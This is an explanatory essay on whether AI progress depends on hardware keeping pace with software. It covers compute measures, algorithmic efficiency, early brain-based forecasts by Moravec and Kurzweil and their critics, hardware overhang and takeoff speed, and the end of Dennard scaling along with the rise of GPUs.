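# Must hardware keep pace with software for AI to be achieved, and what does cloud computing change?

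## What would it mean for hardware to keep pace with software?

Artificial intelligence (AI) consists of programs that run on computer hardware, and different people improve the two. Chip makers produce machines that calculate faster or cost less, while AI researchers look for methods that get better results from the machines they have. A common claim is that hardware and software must advance together, and that AI will not match people across most intellectual work unless hardware keeps pace, no matter how clever the programs become.

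The claim that hardware must keep pace with software for AI to be achieved is plausible but vague. It could be about how large a machine such an AI needs, how much a better program helps on an old machine, how researchers find better programs, or how the growth rates of hardware and software compare. Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the others open, so it helps to define some terms and units before separating them.

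### Compute and what it costs

*Compute* means the amount of calculation available or used, or the hardware that supplies it. The amount is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. The H800, a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the number format common in AI training. GPUs and other chips that do many calculations in parallel are called *accelerators*.

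In practice, no one gets a GPU's peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of training a model by dividing the FLOP in the run by the FLOP one GPU delivers in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a GPU. The FLOP delivered in an hour is the peak speed times 3,600 seconds times the *utilisation*, here the share of peak speed that does useful work. They assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

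A chip that runs twice as fast for the same hourly price halves the cost of a run, and so does the same chip at half the price. Both kinds of hardware progress improve *price-performance*, the amount of calculation a dollar of hardware buys. The other way to get more computing is to buy more chips, which allows a bigger run but doesn't make each calculation cheaper.

Buying more hardware has mattered a great deal for AI. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) starts from an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. It attributes part of this growth to Moore's law, under which chip density doubles about every two years, and the rest to larger budgets and more chips working in parallel. Doubling every two years gives a factor of eight over six years, which leaves a factor of nearly 40,000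 for the rest. The gap has been smaller recently, but the amount of hardware has still grown faster than its cost-effectiveness. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025.

### Three uses of compute

*Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce one model. *Experiment compute* is what researchers use to try out ideas before and between large training runs. *Inference compute* is what it takes to run a trained model each time someone queries it.

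A company's biggest training run is a poor guide to whether it has enough hardware. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% paid for the final training runs of models it released. The shares were about 23% and 12% for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to uses such as trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data and training models that were never released. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, a developer that could afford only its final runs would have to give up most of the compute it now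 pays for.

Inference compute mostly serves customers, but it can also contribute to research when a laboratory uses its own models to write code and test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which models AI research as an economic process, therefore treats training, experiment and inference compute as separate inputs, any of which could run short.

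### Two kinds of software progress

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much compute it takes to reach a fixed result. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) count one method as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result on a test with half the compute. Its *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the compute needed, is then twice as high. Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, a developer could match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks, using 44 times fewer FLOP for training than AlexNet had needed.

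"Algorithmic" is slightly misleading here. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that better training data also lets a model reach a given level of performance with less compute, and may account for much of the gain that people credit to better algorithms.

The other kind of software progress makes something possible that was not possible before, and the measure captures this kind poorly. It starts from AlexNet in 2012, and nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, because nobody ran that experiment. Hernandez and Brown offer a comparison from the board game Go. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-learning system, to the level of the champion-beating program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They conclude that their 44-fold figure probably understates progress, perhaps badly.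 Other advances cannot sensibly be expressed as a saving in compute at all, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs). Its examples include training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and the use of images and tools.

Hardware gains are also hard to separate from software gains. The same essay imagines a company that trains at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40% because the connections between chips have become a bottleneck. Its engineers then rewrite the code and get back to 60%. This is in a sense a 1.5-fold software gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation, and then multiplies by 1.5 for software, has counted the same improvement twice.

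In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, an early language model. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat reached similar scores for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, code that fits the hardware better 2.5, and better data 8. These factors were chosen to be consistent with the total, but they show why a fall in cost alone is no evidence of whether hardware or software was responsible.

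### Effective compute

Since cheaper arithmetic and thriftier methods multiply, researchers often fold them into one quantity:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{algorithmic efficiency} \times \text{physical compute}$$

If algorithmic efficiency triples and physical compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If hardware is frozen, it still triples. Hernandez and Brown multiplied their figure of 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018 to get 7.5 million. They mean that someone who scaled up the methods of 2012 using only more compute, more data and some tuning would have needed about 7.5 million times the compute of 2012 to match the largest systems of 2018.

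The formula assumes that a software gain is worth the same factor at every scale, which matters a great deal for the question of pace. Under this assumption, a method that saves two-thirds of the compute in a small run also saves two-thirds in an enormous one. On Epoch AI's graph of capability against compute, the new method's line then runs parallel to the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses test scores to estimate software progress, makes the same assumption but acknowledges that the real savings might vary with scale.

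Cunningham and colleagues give a compact example of how things could be otherwise. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency and *T* for training compute, and compare two rules for a model's capability:

$$\text{capability} = A \times T \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

If *A* and *T* both start at 10, capability is 100 under either rule. Doubling *A* while leaving the hardware alone raises capability to 200 under the first rule but leaves it at 100 under the second, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. Doubling *T* as well gives 400 under both rules. The second rule is deliberately extreme, but the gain from better software can depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a growing advantage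 over its predecessor as scale increased.

So one should be careful about using effective compute to argue that software can advance alone. The formula has that conclusion built in.

### Four readings of the claim

With these terms, we can divide the claim that hardware must keep pace into four claims. Each has a short name because the evidence for them differs.

1. *The minimum reading*: there is an amount of hardware below which no one can train human-level AI, or below which it cannot run.
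2. *The payoff reading*: software gains bring little unless hardware grows too.
3. *The discovery reading*: researchers cannot find better software without more hardware to experiment on.
4. *The equal-pace reading*: hardware and software must grow at similar rates.

On the minimum reading, AI requires a certain level of hardware but no particular rate of hardware growth. If the world reached that level ten years ago, the reading is true but gives no reason to want more hardware. Better software can also lower the minimum. If an ability takes 1,000 units of effective compute, the hardware must supply 100 units at an algorithmic efficiency of 10, but only 10 units at an efficiency of 100. Claiming that the minimum is fixed therefore requires a further argument that software can reduce the hardware requirement only so far. *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017),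 from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, raised the related possibility that extra hardware makes entirely new tasks feasible as well as improving performance on old ones, but left open how much this matters.

SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula come out true, provide a counterexample to the payoff reading from outside machine learning. Ho and colleagues describe a test in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two pairings solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better software on unimproved machines helped about as much as twenty years of better machines. A minimum hardware requirement could still exist, because some formulas may be so large that no program on the old computers would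 ever finish. SAT solvers are also only one kind of software, and language models might behave differently.

The payoff and discovery readings are easy to confuse because the same episode can support both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing a compute budget between the size of a language model and the amount of its training data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that the rule allotted too little to data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the choice of rule makes little difference at the small scales Kaplan's team tested and more at larger ones, so the correction mattered mainly with big hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction was also expensive to find, since exposing the mistake took a series of massive training runs.

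But an improvement can take a lot of hardware to discover and little to use. For example, a trick might take a thousand costly trial runs to find and then speed up training on any machine, even a laptop. Cunningham and colleagues describe the opposite case, a world in which researchers know exactly which designs would lead to superhuman AI but lack the compute to make good use of them. One reason they give for why the actual world is not like that is that discovery also depends on hardware, since researchers short of compute would have little incentive to look for such designs and no way to check that they worked.

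Hooker (2020) adds in *The Hardware Lottery* that the kind of hardware can matter as well as the amount. An idea may succeed because it suits the hardware available at the time, while a better idea that doesn't suit it looks like a failure.

The literal reading, that hardware and software must improve at the same rate, is the easiest to test and fits the evidence worst. Hernandez and Brown estimate that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition rose 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law delivered only an 11-fold gain, so chips fell behind software. But the total compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold up to 2018, while efficiency rose 25-fold, so by that measure hardware outpaced software. The two rates differed widely on both measures, yet AI advanced quickly throughout.

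Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI had historically raised training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT. GPT-5 was an exception, since its training took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. This counts against the view that each advance needs a matching increase in training compute. It doesn't count against the discovery reading, because data-centre construction continued and kept adding to the supply of compute for experiments. A defender of the first view might reasonably reply that hardware and software need not advance at the same rate as long as neither stalls, but that position is the same as either the payoff or the discovery reading.

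### Compute that exists and compute that someone can use

The world's chips are divided among many owners, although so far "hardware" has meant only a total quantity. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. It puts OpenAI's share of the chips in operation at 10 to 15%, and thinks the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. The world could therefore have several times the minimum hardware for some AI system while the one team that knows how to build it can't get enough.

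AI developers also do not have to own the chips they use. Leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MiniMax does all its research and development on rented machines, according to Denain and Wu. SpaceX has built large data centres for its own AI work. It now rents part of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

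This is *cloud computing*, the on-demand rental of shared computing resources over a network. Renting changes who can use the world's computing hardware and how long they must pay for it, but does not in itself add to the total. The training run from the start of this section, at 1.1 million GPU-hours, would occupy 1,000 GPUs for about seven weeks. A team could rent the GPUs for that time and then return them, instead of buying all 1,000 and having to find another use for them afterward.

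## Why did early forecasters tie AI to hardware, and what did their critics answer?

Forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s who wanted to put a date on human-level AI had no good measure of how fast AI software was improving. They did have a long record of falling hardware prices. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, and Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer, all reasoned from that record to human-level AI within decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

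1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, so that within several decades processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive.
2. If that much processing power is inexpensive, researchers will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades.
3. So human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The *singularity* in their title is an intelligence explosion, in which machines better than people at designing machines design even better ones, and so on.

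Premise 1 combines a claim about the price of computing with a claim about how much computing a brain does. Premise 2 includes the minimum claim that human-level AI is impossible with too little hardware, but also the stronger claim that the software will follow soon after the hardware becomes cheap. Most critics disputed premise 2.

### From the retina to the whole brain

To compare a brain with a computer, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that did part of its job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in an image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes about a billion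 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec multiplied:

$$10^6 \text{ points} \times 10 \text{ per second} \times 100 \text{ instructions} \times 10^5 = 10^{14} \text{ instructions per second}$$

That is 100 million MIPS. The last factor is the least certain because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful calculation for its size as the retina. Moravec called it a risky extrapolation.

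Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

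Moravec expected machines of this power to cost around $1,000 in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because he saw no reason to use one to imitate a person when real people were plentiful and inexpensive.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, reached a higher figure by the same kind of scaling in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He repeated Moravec's retina estimate and added others. One started from software that locates sounds, which he thought would need about 10¹¹ calculations per second to match people. The brain regions that do this hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Another, based on a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, gave about 10¹⁵.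 Kurzweil then raised his working figure to 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, and thought the software would take about a decade longer.

He also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating the neurons in detail, but the gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁹ didn't worry him much. He projected that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about 21. Such large errors about the brain would cause only these short delays as long as exponential growth continued.

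Kurzweil's date for the singularity itself, 2045, is less well supported. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, traces it to the point when the computers produced in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. AI Impacts points out that it is unclear why the great disruption would not come sooner, since Kurzweil expected production to match all human intelligence in the early 2030s.

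### From running a brain to training one

Later estimates used more methods but left the range wide. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, drew on conversations with more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. One generalises Moravec's approach, which is to find a part of the brain that existing programs can imitate and scale up. Another calculates how much computation the laws of physics allow on the brain's energy budget. Carlsmith's main range is about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software.

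One H800 GPU has a peak speed of almost exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Buying one costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind, but at $2 an hour, $1,000 rents one for about three weeks. If Carlsmith's middle figure is about right, the first half of the hardware argument has more or less come true.

All of these figures are about *running* a human-level program. Training one is another matter. Moravec saw this coming: he expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, tried in 2020 to estimate the training compute directly. Her report uses several biological quantities as *anchors*, or reference points:

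- The *lifetime anchor* is the computation that one brain does while a person grows up.
- The *evolution anchor* is the computation it took for evolution to produce human brains.
- The *neural network anchors*, to which she gave most of the weight, are estimates of the compute needed to train an artificial network of about the brain's size with modern methods.
- The *genome anchor* is similar, but with a network about the size of the human genome.

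The simplest version of the lifetime anchor is a short sum. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of that size costs about $2.2 million. AI developers have already exceeded that size. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 (released in 2023), 20 times the lifetime figure, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 (released in 2025), 500 times the lifetime figure.

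Neither model could do most intellectual work as well as people can. So 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2023, and neither was 20 times as much. If AI requires a minimum amount of computation, that minimum may be higher than 10²⁴ FLOP. Or developers may have passed it years ago and lacked the right program, in which case hardware was no longer holding them back. We can't tell which from the training runs, because they only test the programs that developers used.

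If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then some program can reach human level on that much hardware, because the brain in effect runs one. That figure is therefore an upper limit on the minimum hardware needed to run a human-level AI, and a more efficient program might need less. The same reasoning is much weaker for training, because evolution had already partly shaped the newborn's brain, and the lifetime sum leaves out that contribution.

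Estimates that try to include it vary enormously. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, reports in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Cotra gave about even odds that 10³⁵ FLOP, a hundred billion times the lifetime figure, would be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Someone who says that AI needs "brain-level hardware" could mean either number.

### Does good hardware bring good software?

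Moravec had better evidence for premise 2 than one might expect. He listed what robot vision programs could do at each level of computing power. With 1 MIPS they could track a white line, with 10 MIPS follow complex grey patches well enough to guide a missile, and with 100 MIPS follow a road. He also described how hardware changes which kind of software works best. The best programs on a small machine are carefully written by hand, but on a larger machine, programs that adjust their own parameters from examples start to do better, because there are too many parameters for a programmer to set. Text recognition made this shift as computers grew from 10 to 100 MIPS. More hardware can therefore substitute for programming effort, an idea that Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" later made famous.

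His most striking evidence is what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell, the number of research groups rose, and laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and text and speech recognition began to work. So AI did badly in the decades when its hardware stood still, even though people kept working on the software.

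This is only a correlation, and the field had other troubles in those years. But it undermines a common argument against premise 2, that decades of faster computers had produced little AI, because by Moravec's account AI researchers hadn't been using the faster computers.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, made a version of that argument in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), published by Edge. He wrote that software was hardly getting better as machines got faster, and often got slower and more bloated. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but indexing its files took all night. One reason is that tasks grow as processors improve, and doubling the size of a task often much more than doubles the work. Another is what Lanier called brittleness. Small errors can break ordinary software, so large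 programs fill up with old code that nobody dares to change. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without new and unforeseen intellectual achievements.

Lanier's examples are mostly operating systems and office software, which people write line by line. He admitted that he was being slightly unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved. According to Moravec, programs had begun to learn from data in some fields, including speech recognition. So Lanier's complaint applies best to software written line by line, which AI was moving away from. But his point that bigger problems can use up the gains from bigger machines still applies to programs that learn.

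Chalmers (2010), a philosopher, raised the same objection in *The Singularity*, although he took the intelligence explosion seriously. He thought the history of AI showed that software was the main bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and no one had come close. Hardware trends were therefore a poor guide to when AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who also argued that an intelligence explosion was likely to follow human-level AI, did not assume that hardware trends determine software progress.

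Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, went further in a 2011 article against Kurzweil. They wrote that running existing software faster would not be enough, and that the new software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition that barely existed. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists the three routes Allen considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen expected the first to run into a "complexity brake". In the passage that The Dish quotes in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he and Greaves say neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more.

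Kurzweil answered, as he had already argued in his book, that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, most of them repetitive, and he put the unique information at 30 to 100 million bytes, less than the size of a word processor. For example, the genome describes the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the body repeats it billions of times. On this view, researchers need to understand the pattern rather than every variation that Allen and Greaves worried about. Kurzweil added that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data.

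I don't think the genome argument is as strong as Kurzweil needed it to be. A short program can be hard to understand and very hard to find. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil argued understanding would grow quickly, but never estimated how many years it would take or compared its growth with that of hardware, so it could grow quickly and still arrive later than the hardware.

AI mostly took a different route from the one both sides were arguing about. Developers built GPT-4 and its successors by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of human cognition or a scan of anyone's brain. This is closest to Allen's third route. It fits Moravec's view that learning programs improve as computers grow more powerful, and it shows that much AI progress was possible without the neuroscience that Allen and Greaves thought essential. But people still had to invent the networks and the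 training methods, so Chalmers was right that better chips alone wouldn't be enough.

### Do comparisons with the brain mislead?

In 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a hardware-based forecast of a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that he later disowned both the date and the argument. By 2021 Yudkowsky was among the sharpest critics of forecasting AI from hardware.

Yudkowsky objects that brains and computers use resources differently, so how much one uses doesn't tell us how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and Yudkowsky argues that they use computation very differently too. We notice the difference for energy only because we understand how bodies turn food into power, whereas nobody understands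 how the brain turns computation into thought. How much compute an AI needs depends on how much its designers know, so they might need a gigantic computer if they understand little but only a modest one if they understand a lot.

One of the best replies is in the comments on his essay, where Carl Shulman, co-author of the 2010 paper, argues that forecasters are right to use compute. It had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. He thinks hardware explains more of the progress, partly because faster machines also help researchers find better software. His evidence includes tests of old chess programs on new machines and new programs on old machines, and there is no comparable evidence for watts.

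Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that hardware could have done so much. She asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed simple scripted rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied with a rough model in which each method improves with more hardware within a certain range of compute, and the returns fall off steeply beyond it. In this model, old and new methods perform about equally well on a small computer, and a new method helps mainly because it can use a larger one.

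If Xu is right, hardware and software are complements, so new chips would do little for ELIZA and new methods would do little on an old machine, as the payoff reading holds. Xu acknowledged not having tested this. Kosoy's remaining worry was that a forecast like Cotra's needs a smooth relationship between compute and performance that holds when methods change, and she saw no reason to expect one. This seems to me the central issue. The 20-watt comparison shows that matching the brain on one resource proves nothing by itself. But compute could still be more useful for forecasting than watts, because it might have a steady relationship to performance that we can measure without knowing anything about brains.

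Critics and defenders also disagreed about how accurate these forecasts had been. Yudkowsky took Moravec to have predicted strong AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, quoted Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, in which a humanlike computer costs $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. He read this as a forecast of large effects somewhere between those dates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls predicting enough power in a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030, which supports the later end of that range. The commentator Gwern Branwen added that Moravec treated cheap compute as a prerequisite, after which serious research could start. On that reading, the forecast had not failed as of 2021, though a forecast that allows an unspecified delay after the hardware arrives is hard to prove wrong. More broadly, Christiano argued that critics should say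 which method did better. He thought forecasts based on something like the brain's hardware had held up fairly well against the alternatives.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden?

Shulman and Sandberg approached the dispute over premise 2 differently. They supposed that we don't know whether hardware or software is the limit, and asked how each possibility would affect the way AI arrives. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, summarised their talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

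They first argue that software is the limit, because computing hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of computer scientists about twentyfold, while machine intelligence had improved far less. They explain this by arguing that some research steps must happen one after another. Key insights are rare, each experiment has to finish before the next can build on it, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. If so, adding chips or staff would not speed up progress much.

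Suppose instead that hardware is the limit. Researchers know more or less what to build and are waiting for a big enough machine. The first human-level AI then comes early, as soon as someone can afford to run it, and it takes up nearly all the hardware its makers can get. After that, hardware growth limits how far AI can expand, because its makers can't run many more copies, or a much faster one, until somebody makes more chips.

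If software is the limit, chips keep improving after they reach human level, while researchers are still looking for the program. When they find it, the world has far more hardware than one copy needs. This surplus, called a *hardware overhang*, makes the change sudden when AI does arrive. If price-performance doubles every two years and the program comes 20 years after chips reach human level, the budget that would have run one copy at the start of that period runs about 1,000 at the end. Salamon and Bostrom add in *The Intelligence Explosion* that software is easy to copy, so the number of AIs could quickly expand to fill the available machines, or each could think much faster than a person.

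Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently that AI will arrive late but smoothly. He reasoned that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. His argument depends on several assumptions, some of which look doubtful.

One assumption is that the first project will spend close to the most it can afford. Moravec assumed the opposite. If researchers wait until human-level hardware costs $1,000, anyone with a $20 million machine could run about 20,000 copies as soon as the program works. There would be a large overhang even though hardware had been the limit. A project can also afford more hardware once it succeeds, since investors will pay far more for a working AI than for a proposal.

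The history of deep learning gives some support to this objection. Training compute grew 300,000-fold after 2012, far more than chips improved, so AI developers in 2012 must have been using far less compute than the world could have bought. Budgets then rose over six years as results came in, and the systems improved along the way, so an overhang of unspent money can evidently be used up gradually rather than in one jump.

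The argument also treats the hardware needed to create an AI as the hardware needed to run it, but for systems that learn, training takes much more. In the lifetime figures given earlier, training a program takes 10²⁴ FLOP and running it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A developer who wants to finish training in four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, needs machines that deliver 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. When training ends, the same machines can run about 100 copies. A training run the size of Grok 4's, finished in the same time, would leave enough hardware for about 50,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. Real models differ in how much computation they need to run, and chips often do less useful work when running a model than when training it. Still, a developer who uses all its hardware for training ends up with a small overhang of its own, whether hardware or software was the limit.

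The overhang depends on the software arriving nearly complete. If researchers find it piece by piece, each partial version can use the spare hardware, leaving little for the last piece. AI would then arrive late but smoothly, a combination Sandberg thought hard to defend. The first working program might also be very inefficient. If it needed 1,000 times the brain's compute, a single copy would use up the overhang in the example above. Later efficiency improvements could then produce rapid growth on the same chips, which also weakens the claim that growth in the hardware-limited case must wait for new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the possibility of such software-driven growth.

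Brian Tomasik defends the gradual view in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had leaned towards a sudden takeoff until a friend pointed out that computing power severely limits human-level minds. He argues that even a perfect algorithm would face this limit. For example, AIXI(tl), a theoretically optimal design for a general intelligence, would require an astronomical amount of computation. Any such design needs a lot of hardware, a lot of approximations, or both to work in the real world. He adds that AI has nearly always advanced in small steps, and that many gains come from more data, which also needs more hardware to process. Since hardware generally grows steadily, he expects AI to do the same.

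The AIXI(tl) example shows that a brilliant idea can be useless without enough compute, but not that compute will be scarce when the right idea is found. Shulman and Sandberg's two cases differ on that point. Tomasik's observation about small steps seems to me the stronger part of his argument, because small steps would make AI arrive gradually even if plenty of hardware were sitting unused.

Sandberg concluded that if software is the limit, every improvement in chips adds to the overhang and makes the eventual breakthrough more abrupt, leaving less time to make the AI safe. One remedy he considered was to speed up AI software now, which he expected to be very hard. Another was to work on brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, in the hope that it would arrive first. He also suggested building institutions that could prepare for a late breakthrough, perhaps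 even by deliberately slowing Moore's law, though he doubted anyone would want to.

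## Did computing hardware keep improving in the 2000s and 2010s?

Moravec, Kurzweil and the other early forecasters expected computing to keep getting cheaper at about the pace of the 1980s and 1990s. In those decades, each new chip had more transistors than the last, ran faster, and cost less for the work it did. In the mid-2000s, these three measures stopped improving together, so whether hardware has kept improving since then depends on which one is used.

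### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A chip does its arithmetic with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Moore's law concerns only how many of them fit on a chip, and a chip with twice as many is not necessarily faster.

The speed came from a second regularity, Dennard scaling, which takes its name from the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. The power that a transistor uses is roughly

$$P \propto C \times V^2 \times f$$

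where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), *V* is the voltage and *f* is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its old length and width. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, it can work at 0.7 of the old voltage, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power is then 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half of what it was, and its area has also halved. So the new chip could hold twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster, without using more power or giving off more heat.

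By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer cut the supply voltage, *V*, with each generation because transistors leaked too much current. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and much more if engineers lower the voltage at which it switches on. If *V* stays fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power roughly unchanged, so twice as many in the same area give off twice the heat. Even at the old switching speed, the chip gives off 40% more heat per unit area.

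Manufacturers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes per second. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to shortly afterwards. Moore's law lasted longer, though MIT Technology Review's *How AI Can Keep Accelerating After Moore's Law* (2017) reported that Intel was by then taking longer over each new generation of denser chips.

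Chip makers still had more transistors to work with, and they used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Four cores can do four jobs at once, but they won't finish a single job any sooner unless a programmer finds a way to divide it. Coyle and Hampton measured the difference using SPEC, an industry set of tests for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. SPEC's speed score measures how quickly a machine finishes one task, and its rate score measures how many tasks it finishes in a given time. After 2005 the speed scores improved more slowly, while the rate scores kept to their old trend for another ten years.

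### Why neural networks suited the new chips

GPUs had always worked in parallel. To draw a frame of a video game, a chip does the same short calculation for many points on the screen, and most of these calculations can run at the same time. Early GPUs had separate circuits for the different stages of drawing. In 2006 Nvidia replaced them with a uniform set of small processors that could do a wider range of operations, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software for programming these processors, which made it practical to use them for work other than graphics.

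Neural networks turned out to be work that many slow processors can share. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications, which can all happen at the same time because none of them uses the result of another. Together they multiply a list of numbers by a matrix, and training also consists mostly of such multiplications. In contrast, a typical office program makes a long series of small decisions that each depend on the one before, so a thousand slow processors would sit idle most of the time.

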